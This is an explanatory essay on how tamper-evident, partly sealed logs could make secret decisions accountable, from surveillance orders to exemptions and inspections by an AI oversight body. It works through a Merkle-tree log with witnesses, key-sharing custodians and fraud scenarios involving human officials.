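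SAMPL puts an independent body, the Enforcer, between the police and the company. The police send each request to the Enforcer, which forwards it only if it falls within the judge's order. The company's reply also goes through the Enforcer. The emails are encrypted, and the Enforcer knows the customer only by a pseudonym, but it can read the dates on the messages and block any from outside the permitted period. The police then get the decryption key from the company.

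So that the emails can be checked, the company puts each batch of a customer's messages in a Merkle tree, and the customer signs the top hash. This prevents the company from inventing emails to frame someone. But every customer would need software that signs batches of mail for years, in case a judge orders surveillance. In tests, the main checks on replies covering 30 customers and 50 days took just under ten seconds.

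Of these designs, only SAMPL can stop excessive disclosure before it happens, but it requires everyone to trust the Enforcer. Panwar and colleagues propose giving that role to an existing watchdog, such as the Justice Department's inspector general, which now investigates after the event. They acknowledge that data exchange outside the system "is difficult to prevent when both parties are complicit". For example, an FBI agent could still phone a cooperative employee and ask for data.

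### Has anyone adopted one?

In August 2018, MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that Frankle's team was exploring a partnership with individual federal judges to build a prototype for real use. Smith hoped that court administrators would "embrace the possibility". Neither that article nor the papers on the 2018 design, VAMS and SAMPL mention a court or government that had adopted such a system. The designers tested their prototypes mostly on invented data.

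Neither paper explains the lack of adoption, but both describe obstacles. Frankle and colleagues describe the courts as averse to risk, and even a sealed entry carries some risk. In a district with little crime, a gang might change its habits if it saw that the local judge had approved any surveillance at all. A judge could avoid this by posting in the name of a whole region's courts, though the public would then learn less. Hicks and colleagues note that police forces and phone companies would have to build the infrastructure, either voluntarily or because the law required it. They think Britain's auditor may already have the power to make them do so.

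Courts have also found simpler ways to be more open. In 2013 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia announced a web page that would list search and arrest warrants once the police had carried them out, unless a judge sealed them. Smith began limiting seals and gag orders to 180 days, with extensions if the investigation was continuing. An expiry date is simple and deals with forgotten seals, but it can't show whether the police asked a company for more than the judge allowed.

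## A log of inspections and exemptions for an AI oversight body

Secrecy in AI oversight already resembles that of sealed court orders. The US government helps decide which companies may use certain AI models before release, and it keeps secret both those decisions and its rules for making them. European law lets authorities allow a risky system into use before its safety assessment is finished, and the relevant article doesn't require them to tell the public.

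### Thirty records, none released

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), telling several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

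The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now in effect licenses AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and it launched the model widely only after officials agreed. The Center, a fierce critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

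The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big AI companies have read it but most open-source developers haven't. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

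Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that it wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter of 30 October came with an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

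| Records | Pages | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework, dated 31 July |
| 1 | 7 | A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May |
| 28 | 46 | Messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access, 25 June to 17 September |

The government's reasons for secrecy included national security and commercial confidentiality, because it had derived the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those reasons. Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, since a spy would want to know who has early access to a model that is good at hacking, but the need to keep the number of clearances secret is less clear.

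The index is a crude version of a log with sealed entries, because it gives each record's type and date but not its contents. But it came out four months after the earliest of the 28 messages, and only because somebody sued. The government also compiled it from its own search, so outsiders can't tell whether there was a 29th message. Bot Mutiny notes that two entries share page number 022, which is probably a slip and came to light only because the pages were numbered.

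### Exemptions in Europe

The EU AI Act requires companies to show that a "high-risk" AI system meets certain requirements before they sell it. *Article 46* lets a national authority allow a system into use while the assessment is unfinished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an emergency, police and civil protection services can start using a system without permission, provided they request it "during or after the use" and without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

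The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, but it may leave out sensitive police data. If nobody objects within 15 days, an ordinary authorisation counts as justified. Dates matter because police can ask for permission after they start using a system. If they started in April, someone has to be able to tell whether they asked in April or in June, and under Article 46 the police and the authority hold those records.

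The Act also creates a searchable public database of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 49* explains that certain systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure, non-public section instead. Only the Commission and national market surveillance authorities may read that section, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

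Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It doesn't seem to have postponed Articles 46 and 49, so they have probably applied since August, though there are still few requirements to be exempted from.

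### Exemptions in a draft treaty

An international body would have secrets too. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* illustrates how states might prevent the creation of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that many of their numbers are guesses.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A new agency's 15-member council could grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology, and the agency would supervise the exempted runs. States would have to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance. The agency would keep what it learned about these runs confidential unless it found a violation. It would then give all members enough information to judge for themselves. If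 a majority of the council agreed, the agency could inspect a suspected site within 24 hours, but inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

If the agency doesn't answer a report within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although the agency can extend the period. This approval produces no document, so a log that recorded only written decisions would not include it. An official could then help a developer by not answering its report, and the log would not show it.

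A single agency also lacks the safeguard of separate records, which two rival states have when they inspect each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other. For thirteen years, American inspectors watched the trucks leaving a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could keep its own notes, which the other couldn't rewrite. Treaties with many members rely on an institution's inspectors about ten times as often, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new institution for AI. If that institution holds the only complete file, its members have to trust it not to change the file.

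### Records of everyone except the overseer

Most proposals for AI governance records concern the companies or their machines. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. The draft treaty would have states register their large clusters of AI chips and update the register every 90 days. It also provides for custody records when chips move and certificates when they are destroyed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Apple's and Meta's public logs record the software on their AI servers.

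None of these has the overseer log its own decisions in a form that outsiders can check. There seems to be no published design for that, so the one below is new. It combines parts of certificate logs, key directories and the designs for secret court orders, and nobody has tried them together for this purpose.

### What goes into an entry

Everyone can read these parts of an entry as soon as the body logs it:

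| Part | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 41 | Reveals gaps and duplicates |
| Type | Exemption granted | Lets outsiders count decisions |
| Date of decision | 10 June 2027 | Can be compared with the time of logging |
| Commitment | 64 digits and letters | Fixes the sealed text |
| Disclosure date | 10 June 2029 | Obliges the body to open the entry by then |
| Signature | The oversight body's | Shows who made the entry |

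The sealed text names the developer and gives the terms of the exemption or the findings of the inspection. The developer signs this text too, so that neither side can later claim to have agreed to something else. The developer's signature has to be sealed along with the text, because anyone could otherwise quickly identify the developer by testing the signature against the public keys of the dozen or so leading developers. The public therefore can't check the developer's signature until the entry is opened.

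A developer might refuse to sign a report it dislikes. The body must then be able to log the report with a note of the refusal, or every developer could veto its own inspection.

The body numbers each case when it opens it, before anyone knows the outcome. It would open a case whenever a developer applies for an exemption or an inspection falls due. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states have tended not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. If every such alert also opened a numbered case, a decision not to inspect would leave an entry in the log.

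Each case would need a closing entry within a fixed time. If the rules treat 30 days of silence as approval, the closing entry would be "approved by default". Police who start using a system in an emergency would log "emergency use begun" within a day, so they couldn't choose the date afterwards.

Under these rules, the 28 American messages would have appeared as 28 dated entries while the clearances were still under way, without the partners' names. The public parts could still reveal confidential details. If only one company is known to be finishing a large model, an exemption logged that week is probably for that company. The body could use vaguer types, such as "decision", and publish totals every quarter, though outsiders would learn less.

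### Who must refuse an unlogged exemption

An exemption should have no effect until it is in the log, and somebody other than the developer has to enforce this. If the developer rents its computers, the data-centre company can refuse to start the run. If the exemption concerns early access to a model, the partners who receive the model can refuse it. The developer gives them the sealed text, the random string that went into the commitment, and an inclusion proof. They then make four checks:

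1. They hash the text with the random string and compare the result with the commitment in the entry.
2. They check the inclusion proof against the tree head.
3. They check that enough witnesses have signed that tree head within the past two days.
4. They search the log for any later entry in the same case that changes or withdraws the exemption.

Many large developers own their data centres, so no outside operator could refuse their runs. For these developers, the law could make a court the relying party. A developer accused of exceeding a limit could use an exemption as a defence only if it had an inclusion proof dating from before the run.

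The rule can't cover inspections, which need nobody's acceptance. They would depend on the case numbers and on signed receipts.

### Ten witnesses and three custodians

Suppose the log has ten witnesses, and software accepts a tree head only if at least seven of them have signed it. A court, the legislature's audit office and a university could be the three witnesses in the body's own country. The other seven could be foreign regulators, universities and AI developers. No country would have more than three witnesses, so no single government could force a split view or halt the log. The witnesses would sign at noon every day, even when there were no new entries.

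The witnesses never see the sealed texts, but somebody has to be able to open an entry before its disclosure date. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that secretly lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. An entry that stayed sealed until after the vote would be of little use to the Democrats.

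A court, a legislative committee that includes opposition members, and an independent inspector general could share the power to open entries early, with the agreement of any two being enough. Each would store an encrypted copy of every sealed text with its random string, and the oversight body would divide the decryption key among them using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979.

In a toy version, the key is 7. The body picks a random number, 5, and counts up from 7 in steps of 5. It gives 12 to the court, 17 to the committee and 22 to the inspector general. The court and the committee know their numbers are one step apart, so they can work out that each step is 5 and go back one step from 12 to get 7. The committee and the inspector general can do the same by going back two steps from 17. The court alone can't work out the key, because 12 also fits a key of 2 with steps of 10. Real systems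 use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that a custodian can learn nothing about the key from one share.

The body might deposit the wrong text or a useless key. To discourage this, two custodians could open a random sample of deposits each year. The sample would be computed from the witnesses' latest signatures, which the body can't predict. If 5% of the deposits are bad, a sample of 60 has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing them all. But a single bad deposit among 3,000 has only a 2% chance of being in the sample. Exemptions should be rare enough that the custodians can open all of them and sample only the routine inspections.

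### Ten years of entries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gives an idea of how many inspections an AI oversight body might log. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Certificate logs receive about 3,000 entries every ten seconds.

With one entry per activity, ten years would produce 30,000 entries. Because that is less than 2^15 (32,768), an inclusion proof needs at most 15 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 480 bytes. If each activity had separate entries for opening the case, recording the result and unsealing it, the log would hold 90,000 entries, and a proof would need up to 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

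An entry with one ordinary signature might take up 300 bytes, so 30,000 entries would take up 9 megabytes. If each entry had a quantum-resistant signature of 2,420 bytes instead, the total would be about 80 megabytes. A newspaper could download the whole log and keep it on a memory stick.

A simple hash chain would also work at this size. But with a Merkle tree, a data-centre company can check a single exemption without downloading the whole log, and existing witness software can sign the tree heads as they are. The sealed texts would take up much more space than the log, especially if they included evidence from inspections.

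### One exemption, five ways

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to train a drug-design model in a country that limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations. It needs three times that many, and it rents its computers from a data-centre company. The oversight body must log every decision within two days. An exemption takes effect when the witnesses first sign a tree head that covers it.

#### The body logs it honestly

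1. On 1 June 2027 Larkfield applies. The body opens case 41, logs the application and gives Larkfield a signed receipt.
2. On 10 June the body approves one run of up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Both sign the text, and the body logs the commitment that afternoon.
3. At noon on 11 June the witnesses sign the new tree head, and the exemption takes effect.
4. Larkfield shows the data-centre company the text, the random string and the proof. The company makes its four checks and starts the run.
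5. On 10 June 2029 the body publishes the text and the random string, and anyone can compare them with the commitment.

A journalist who reads the log on 11 June 2027 learns that the body has granted an exemption in case 41, but not who received it. The legislative committee can find out the same day if one other custodian agrees to open the entry.

#### The body doesn't log it

The body sends Larkfield a signed letter instead. The data-centre company asks for an inclusion proof, doesn't get one, and refuses to start the run.

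If Larkfield owned its computers, it could go ahead. Readers of the log would still see an application in case 41 with no outcome, and once the deadline had passed they could ask why. If Larkfield had made its request privately instead of filing an application, the log would contain no trace of the case, and the public would learn of it only if someone leaked the letter. The leaked letter would be strong evidence, because it has the body's signature and anyone can read the whole log to confirm that there is no matching entry. The letter would also be useless to Larkfield as a defence in court.

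#### The body grants it in June and dates it March

This time Larkfield trains the model in April, on its own computers and without permission. On 10 June a friendly official signs an exemption backdated to 12 March.

If the official puts 12 March in the public part of the entry, every reader can see that the body logged the decision 90 days after it was supposedly made, although the limit is two days. If he puts 10 June there and 12 March in the sealed text, the custodians will find the contradiction when they unseal it. In either case, the witnesses' tree heads show that the exemption entered the log between noon on 10 June and noon on 11 June, so it can't cover a run in April.

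To backdate the entry to March, the body would have to change the log's history, and the witnesses would refuse to sign the result. It could have logged a sealed exemption for Larkfield in March in case it needed one later. But that exemption would have had its own case number and disclosure date, and the custodians would have had a copy since March.

#### The body changes the terms later

Larkfield has an exemption for 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but by September it has used 5 × 10²⁴. The oversight body changes the 3 in the exemption to a 5, and both it and Larkfield sign the new version.

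Their agreement doesn't help them, because the new text doesn't match the June commitment. They can't claim to have lost the original either, since the custodians and the data-centre company have copies. The body could lawfully raise the limit by logging an amendment in case 41, but only for operations after the amendment took effect.

The false text could still circulate until someone opens the entry, which might not happen until June 2029. An official who reads it before then without hashing it will probably believe it.

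#### The legislature sees a different log

The oversight body shows the data-centre company a log that includes the exemption, but shows the legislature a version with a routine inspection in the same position.

Even if the government's three witnesses sign both versions, only one version can get the seven signatures it needs. If the company's version gets them, the committee's software rejects the other.

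The body could instead give the committee the genuine tree head from noon on 10 June, before it logged the exemption. All the signatures would be valid, but after two days the software would reject them as too old.

The body might find it simpler to hand the committee a printed summary that leaves out the exemption. The witnesses can't do anything about that, so the committee's staff would have to download the log and check it themselves. With 30,000 entries, a laptop could recompute the top hash in less than a second.

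## Would the log make the body accountable? The argument premise by premise

The frauds in the Larkfield example fail because somebody checks the log and acts on the result. A record alone doesn't make anyone accountable. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, use a standard model in which one party owes an account of its actions and another can examine that account and respond. The case that a log would achieve this for an AI oversight body has six premises:

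1. Officials can record each of the body's important acts as a separate entry.
2. Somebody outside the body knows enough to spot a bad or missing entry and has a reason to object.
3. Enough independent witnesses will sign the tree heads, and will keep signing.
4. The information that the log gives away does little harm.
5. Somebody can punish the body or undo what it has done.
6. Keeping the log doesn't displace real scrutiny.

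A body that hides or backdates a decision will probably face consequences if all six premises are true, but if even one is false, a perfectly accurate log could have no effect.

### Premise 1: officials can record each act

An informal conversation between colleagues is harder to log than a signed exemption. From 2003 to 2008, employees of three phone companies worked inside an FBI unit that analysed telephone records. Fine (2010) described the unit's practices to Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*. The unit gave the companies at least 722 letters that claimed an emergency, and most of them promised subpoenas that nobody had requested. Sometimes the companies' employees wrote the letters and handed them to agents to sign. Agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on post-it notes. The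 employees also gave agents what both sides called "sneak peeks", looking up a number for them or letting them read the screen, often without recording the request.

A log would contain a sneak peek only if someone at the screen chose to enter it. An AI inspector who spends months in a developer's offices could become just as friendly with the staff and tell them not to worry about a limit.

One remedy is to make the recorded channel the normal way to communicate. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a demonstration of nuclear licensing in which software agents act for the regulator and the applicant. Every message between them goes into an append-only ledger with its time and sender. Authorised staff can read the ledger immediately, and public access can be delayed. But an official could still discuss an application by phone, and the ledger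 wouldn't record the call.

The law could also require courts and the official's successors to ignore unrecorded assurances. A developer planning an expensive training run would then want its assurance recorded in the log. A developer might still accept a private promise for a short run that would finish before the friendly official left office.

A separate problem is that the body might never open an inspection. Under the proposed design, an alert about unusual computing opens a numbered case, but the body could prevent alerts by setting the threshold too high or leaving the equipment switched off. It would be safer if somebody else logged the alert. For example, if the rule required a case whenever a site's electricity use rose by 50 megawatts in a month, the grid company could log the rise, and readers of the log would notice if no case followed.

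The premise therefore holds for formal decisions and for events that outsiders can measure. It fails for favours between people who trust each other.

### Premise 2: somebody else knows and objects

A website's owner has good reason to complain about a false certificate, but neither party to an improper exemption has much reason to report it, because the developer benefits and the official who granted it wants to keep his job. The designers of the 2018 log for court orders admitted that their system fails when the two parties to a secret cooperate. If the developer owns its data centre, the two can hide the exemption without anyone else's help, so an objection has to come from someone outside the arrangement.

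Secret exemptions for American oil refineries show where it might come from. Refineries must add a certain amount of biofuel, such as ethanol, to the fuel supply, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can exempt small ones that would suffer disproportionate hardship. DTN's *Ethanol Groups Press EPA for SRE Info* (2020) reports 85 exemptions since 2016, amounting to about 4 billion gallons of biofuel demand.

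A law firm representing the refineries asked the EPA to keep their exemption applications secret, even from the Department of Agriculture, according to Reuters' *U.S. refiners urge EPA to keep biofuel waiver requests secret from USDA* (2019). Ethanol producers wanted disclosure because each exemption could reduce their sales. They learned of three exemptions from news articles and company filings, and sued. Writing for the appeals court in *Renewable Fuels Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Briscoe (2020) held that lower prices and revenues gave the producers the right to sue, and that the EPA had exceeded its authority in all three cases. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected one of the appeals court's reasons, its reading of the word "extension".

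The producers also sued for documents. The EPA had not published any of its decisions on individual refineries from 2015 to 2017, according to the opinion in *Renewable Fuels Association et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Justia). It then released 72 of them, many without the refinery's name and location.

So the people with a motive to object lacked the facts. With a log, they would have learned within days that each exemption existed, even if the refinery's name had been sealed.

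However, sealed entries could cause challengers to miss the deadline to sue. Under the law in the refinery case, challengers have 60 days to sue after the government publishes a decision. The EPA never published the three exemptions, so the court held that the 60 days had not started. If a sealed log entry counted as publication, Larkfield's rivals could lose their right to sue nearly two years before they learned who had the exemption. The deadline should run from the day the body opens the entry.

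AI developers may be less willing to sue than ethanol producers were. An ethanol producer will never need a refinery's exemption, but a rival AI developer may want one next year from the same officials. Other possible objectors have their own reasons to keep quiet:

| Possible objector | What they may know | Why they might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | That a competitor's model is more capable than the rules should allow | They may want exemptions too |
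| Other states | What their own experts and intelligence services find out | They may be trading favours |
| Staff at the developer or the body | What actually happened | They could lose their jobs |
| Data-centre operators | How much computing the developer used | The developer is a customer |

Other states can be persistent. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned drug before the Tokyo Olympics. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepted a Chinese ruling that contamination was the cause, and the swimmers were free to compete. According to Swimming World, the case became public only before the 2024 Paris Olympics, and an investigator appointed by WADA cleared the agency of wrongdoing. Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, complained in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* that WADA had refused an independent audit. A public count of positive tests that ended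 without a penalty could have started the argument three years earlier, though it would not have shown whether WADA was right.

### Premise 3: the witnesses will stay

A rival state would make a good witness because it is unlikely to help the body deceive anyone. It also wouldn't need access to any secrets.

But a state that distrusts the body may also leave. The United States withheld its $3.6 million in dues for 2024 because of the swimming affair. WADA responded that American representatives would be barred from its foundation board or executive committee, according to AFP's *US withholds $3.6m payment to WADA* (2025). One of the agency's fiercest critics thus lost its place in its governance. A state's right to act as a witness should not depend on paying its dues.

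Suppose one country withdraws its three witnesses from the proposed ten. The other seven just meet the threshold, so the log can continue, but any one of them could now halt it. The members might retire the three missing keys and require five signatures out of seven. Under the quorum rule, the log could then tolerate two dishonest witnesses or two missing ones, down from three of either.

The body might try to exploit this by driving out the states that trust it least and replacing their witnesses with friendly ones. If it had three accomplices at home and recruited three more, it would need only one honest signature for each version of a split view. At least seven of the existing ten witnesses should therefore have to explicitly approve any change to the witness list. Everyone's software should also switch to the new list at the same log entry, because the quorum rule fails if people rely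 on different lists.

Under these rules, the premise looks easier to satisfy than the others. Running a witness takes few resources and is mostly automatic, although most existing witnesses offer only a test service.

### Premise 4: the log gives little away

The US government has argued in court that even publishing a count can help an enemy. In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish how many national security requests for user data it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI said the figures were classified, and an appeals court sided with the government, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023).

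The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2024) argues that exact figures would provide "a roadmap to adversaries" by showing whether surveillance might be taking place at a particular company, and how much. Companies may publish only ranges. The narrowest is 0–99, and to use it they must combine all types of request and report once a year. A company that received no requests has to give the same range as one that received 99, presumably because it would help a spy to know which services the FBI has never approached.

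Ranges like these would make an oversight log nearly useless. The US government's 28 clearance messages to AI companies would have appeared as "0–99", the same entry as if it had sent none.

Inspections are more sensitive than exemptions. Suppose the body logs a new inspection case at noon on Monday and its inspectors arrive on Tuesday. A developer with hidden chips could read the log and move them overnight. The body could add dummy entries so that the same number appeared every day, but then nobody could count the real ones.

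The count would come back eventually, because a commitment to the word "dummy" can't later open as an exemption. The body could also publish a total earlier without revealing which entries were real. Each entry would carry an extra commitment to the number 1 if it was a real exemption or 0 if it was a dummy. With the toy Pedersen commitments from earlier (the remainder of 2ᵐ × 3ʳ after division by 23), three entries might look like this:

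| Entry | m (hidden) | r (hidden) | Commitment (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | |

At the end of the quarter the body publishes the two totals, 2 and 9. Anyone can multiply the three public commitments to get 18 × 12 × 8 = 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, and check that 2² × 3⁹ = 78,732 leaves the same remainder. The public learns that there were two exemptions, but not which two entries contained them. Each entry would also need a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a 0 or a 1. Without that proof, the body could cancel out an exemption by committing to −1 in another entry. If the body marked a real exemption as a dummy, the data-centre company would see the 0 and refuse it.

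On the first of each month, the body could log a single sealed entry containing that month's inspection plan. The entry would appear even if no inspections were planned, so it would not warn anyone that one was coming. When the body opened the entry at the end of the month, readers could compare the plan with the inspections that took place. Inspections arranged at short notice could be logged once the inspectors were inside the building.

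These measures probably reduce the harm enough for a civilian regulator. A security agency would still object to exact totals, and legislators would have to decide whether the objection was justified.

### Premise 5: somebody can punish the body

When Chrome phased out Symantec's certificates, websites could get new ones from another authority. But a country is likely to have one main AI regulator, and a treaty would have one agency. If the treaty's members stopped recognising that agency, developers would have no overseer, which some of them would welcome.

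Within a country, judges can strike down individual exemptions, as they did in the ethanol case, but punishing the officials who granted them is harder. In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026), which affects any future AI regulator there. A president could use this power to dismiss an official who granted an improper exemption. But a president who had asked for the exemption could also dismiss an official who refused to grant it or insisted on logging it.

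WADA's dispute with the United States shows that a single member may have little power over an international body. The dues the United States withheld were about 6% of WADA's annual budget of roughly $56 million. WADA said extra money from other governments had substantially reduced the effect, according to eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*. American law now makes further payments conditional on an outside audit, but WADA can apparently manage without the money.

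A chip supplier, a data-centre company or another member state can each refuse to recognise an unlogged exemption on its own, without a vote. A state that discovers a large training run without a valid entry can treat it as an ordinary breach of the treaty. But neither response is available when an inspection never took place.

The members could agree in advance on penalties for such failures. For example, if the body left a case open past its deadline or signed two conflicting tree heads, it could automatically lose the power to grant new exemptions until it had explained the failure to its council. Inspections would continue, so the penalty wouldn't leave developers unsupervised. The body would need to accept this rule at the start, before any powerful member had an exemption to protect.

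Even then, somebody has to enforce the suspension. This is the weakest premise for an international body, because the states powerful enough to discipline it are also likely to be home to the developers that want exemptions.

### Premise 6: the log doesn't displace scrutiny

An organisation can change its behaviour to suit its records. Chappidi and colleagues use the term accountability capture for when record-keeping for accountability reorganises the work it documents, with side effects that may be good or bad. They surveyed 100 people who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

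A tamper-evident log would expose that trick, because both the original and altered versions would leave traces. It would be less effective against people who delay an entry, choose a flattering category or avoid work they have to record. The survey covered users of an online recruitment platform, mostly in companies, so it is only a rough guide to how inspectors would behave.

Something similar may have happened at the FBI, which can use national security letters to demand customer records without a court order. The bureau issued 49,425 of these letters in 2006 and about 20% fewer in 2007. According to emptywheel's *The FBI Has Significant Problems Counting Its National Security Letters*, the inspector general's only suggested explanation for the drop was that closer scrutiny had led agents to use other methods. Bad counting could also explain part of it, as the post's title implies.

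Even a complete and unaltered log can fail to establish the fact that matters. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two AI agents at one company, one with permission to read confidential documents about a merger and the other with permission to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first read the documents and the second sent messages, but not whether the confidential information reached the traders, which a court would need to know.

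Janssen argues that a record can settle such a question only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses, such as "protected data" or "external recipient", and records the relevant connection between them, such as whether one message drew on another. Even then, the gain is "legibility, not truthfulness", because someone can classify events falsely. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer questions from different kinds of record, but hasn't reported results. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on receipts for decisions made by AI software, likewise warns that logging can support the human oversight the EU AI Act requires but doesn't satisfy the requirement by itself.

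The proposed entries have the weakness Janssen describes. They show when Larkfield's exemption took effect and, once opened, what it allowed. A court would also want to know whether the exemption was in force when the run began and whether the run stayed within it. The data-centre company should therefore log when the run started and ended and how much computing it used, under case 41.

None of this shows that a log would make inspectors less thorough. The danger is that ministers cite a complete log as proof that the inspections were good, and then cut the inspectors' budget.

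### Inspectors general and sealed registers

An inspector general can open an agency's files, which a reader of a public log cannot do. Fine (2007) gave Congress an example in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests*. His staff compared the FBI's database of national security letters with case files in four field offices, and found about 17% more letters in the files than in the database. The FBI's reports to Congress relied on the database and so understated the total. If the FBI had copied the database into a public log, the log would have omitted the same letters.

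However, inspectors general depend on the government they inspect. President Trump fired 17 of them on one day in January 2025, including those at nearly every cabinet department, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. A federal judge found that the firings broke the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that the administration had also paused funding for the council of inspectors general, and that congressional auditors had found flaws in the system for overseeing the inspectors.

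A log couldn't have protected the inspectors general from being fired, but if each had logged every investigation under a number when it began, the public could have seen how many stopped after the firings. That record would remain after an inspector was gone, though it would still take an inspector to find acts that were never logged.

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe a "recursive oversight problem", in which each new overseer also learns the secrets and could misuse them. They argue that cryptography can overcome this by letting an auditor run an agreed test on hidden data and learn only the result. For example, outsiders could confirm that no sealed exemption allowed more than a certain amount of computing, without reading the exemptions. This would limit what an overseer learns, but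 it wouldn't help against one who is lazy or corrupt, and somebody would still have to choose the tests.

The simplest alternative is a sealed register at a court. The oversight body would deposit a copy of each decision, and a clerk would date it and give it the next number. If the clerk also published the numbers and dates, the public could count the decisions and see any gaps. The court would have the full text, so a judge could read it in an emergency. Houston's Green Book worked in much the same way, although the judges there rarely unsealed anything.

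For a national regulator in a country with trustworthy courts, a register like this would provide much of what the log offers, with far less software. The log would also protect against a clerk changing the register and let a data-centre company check an exemption quickly. An international body would gain more from a log, because its members may not agree on a court they all trust. Each member could instead run a witness, so none would have to take another's word for what the log contained.
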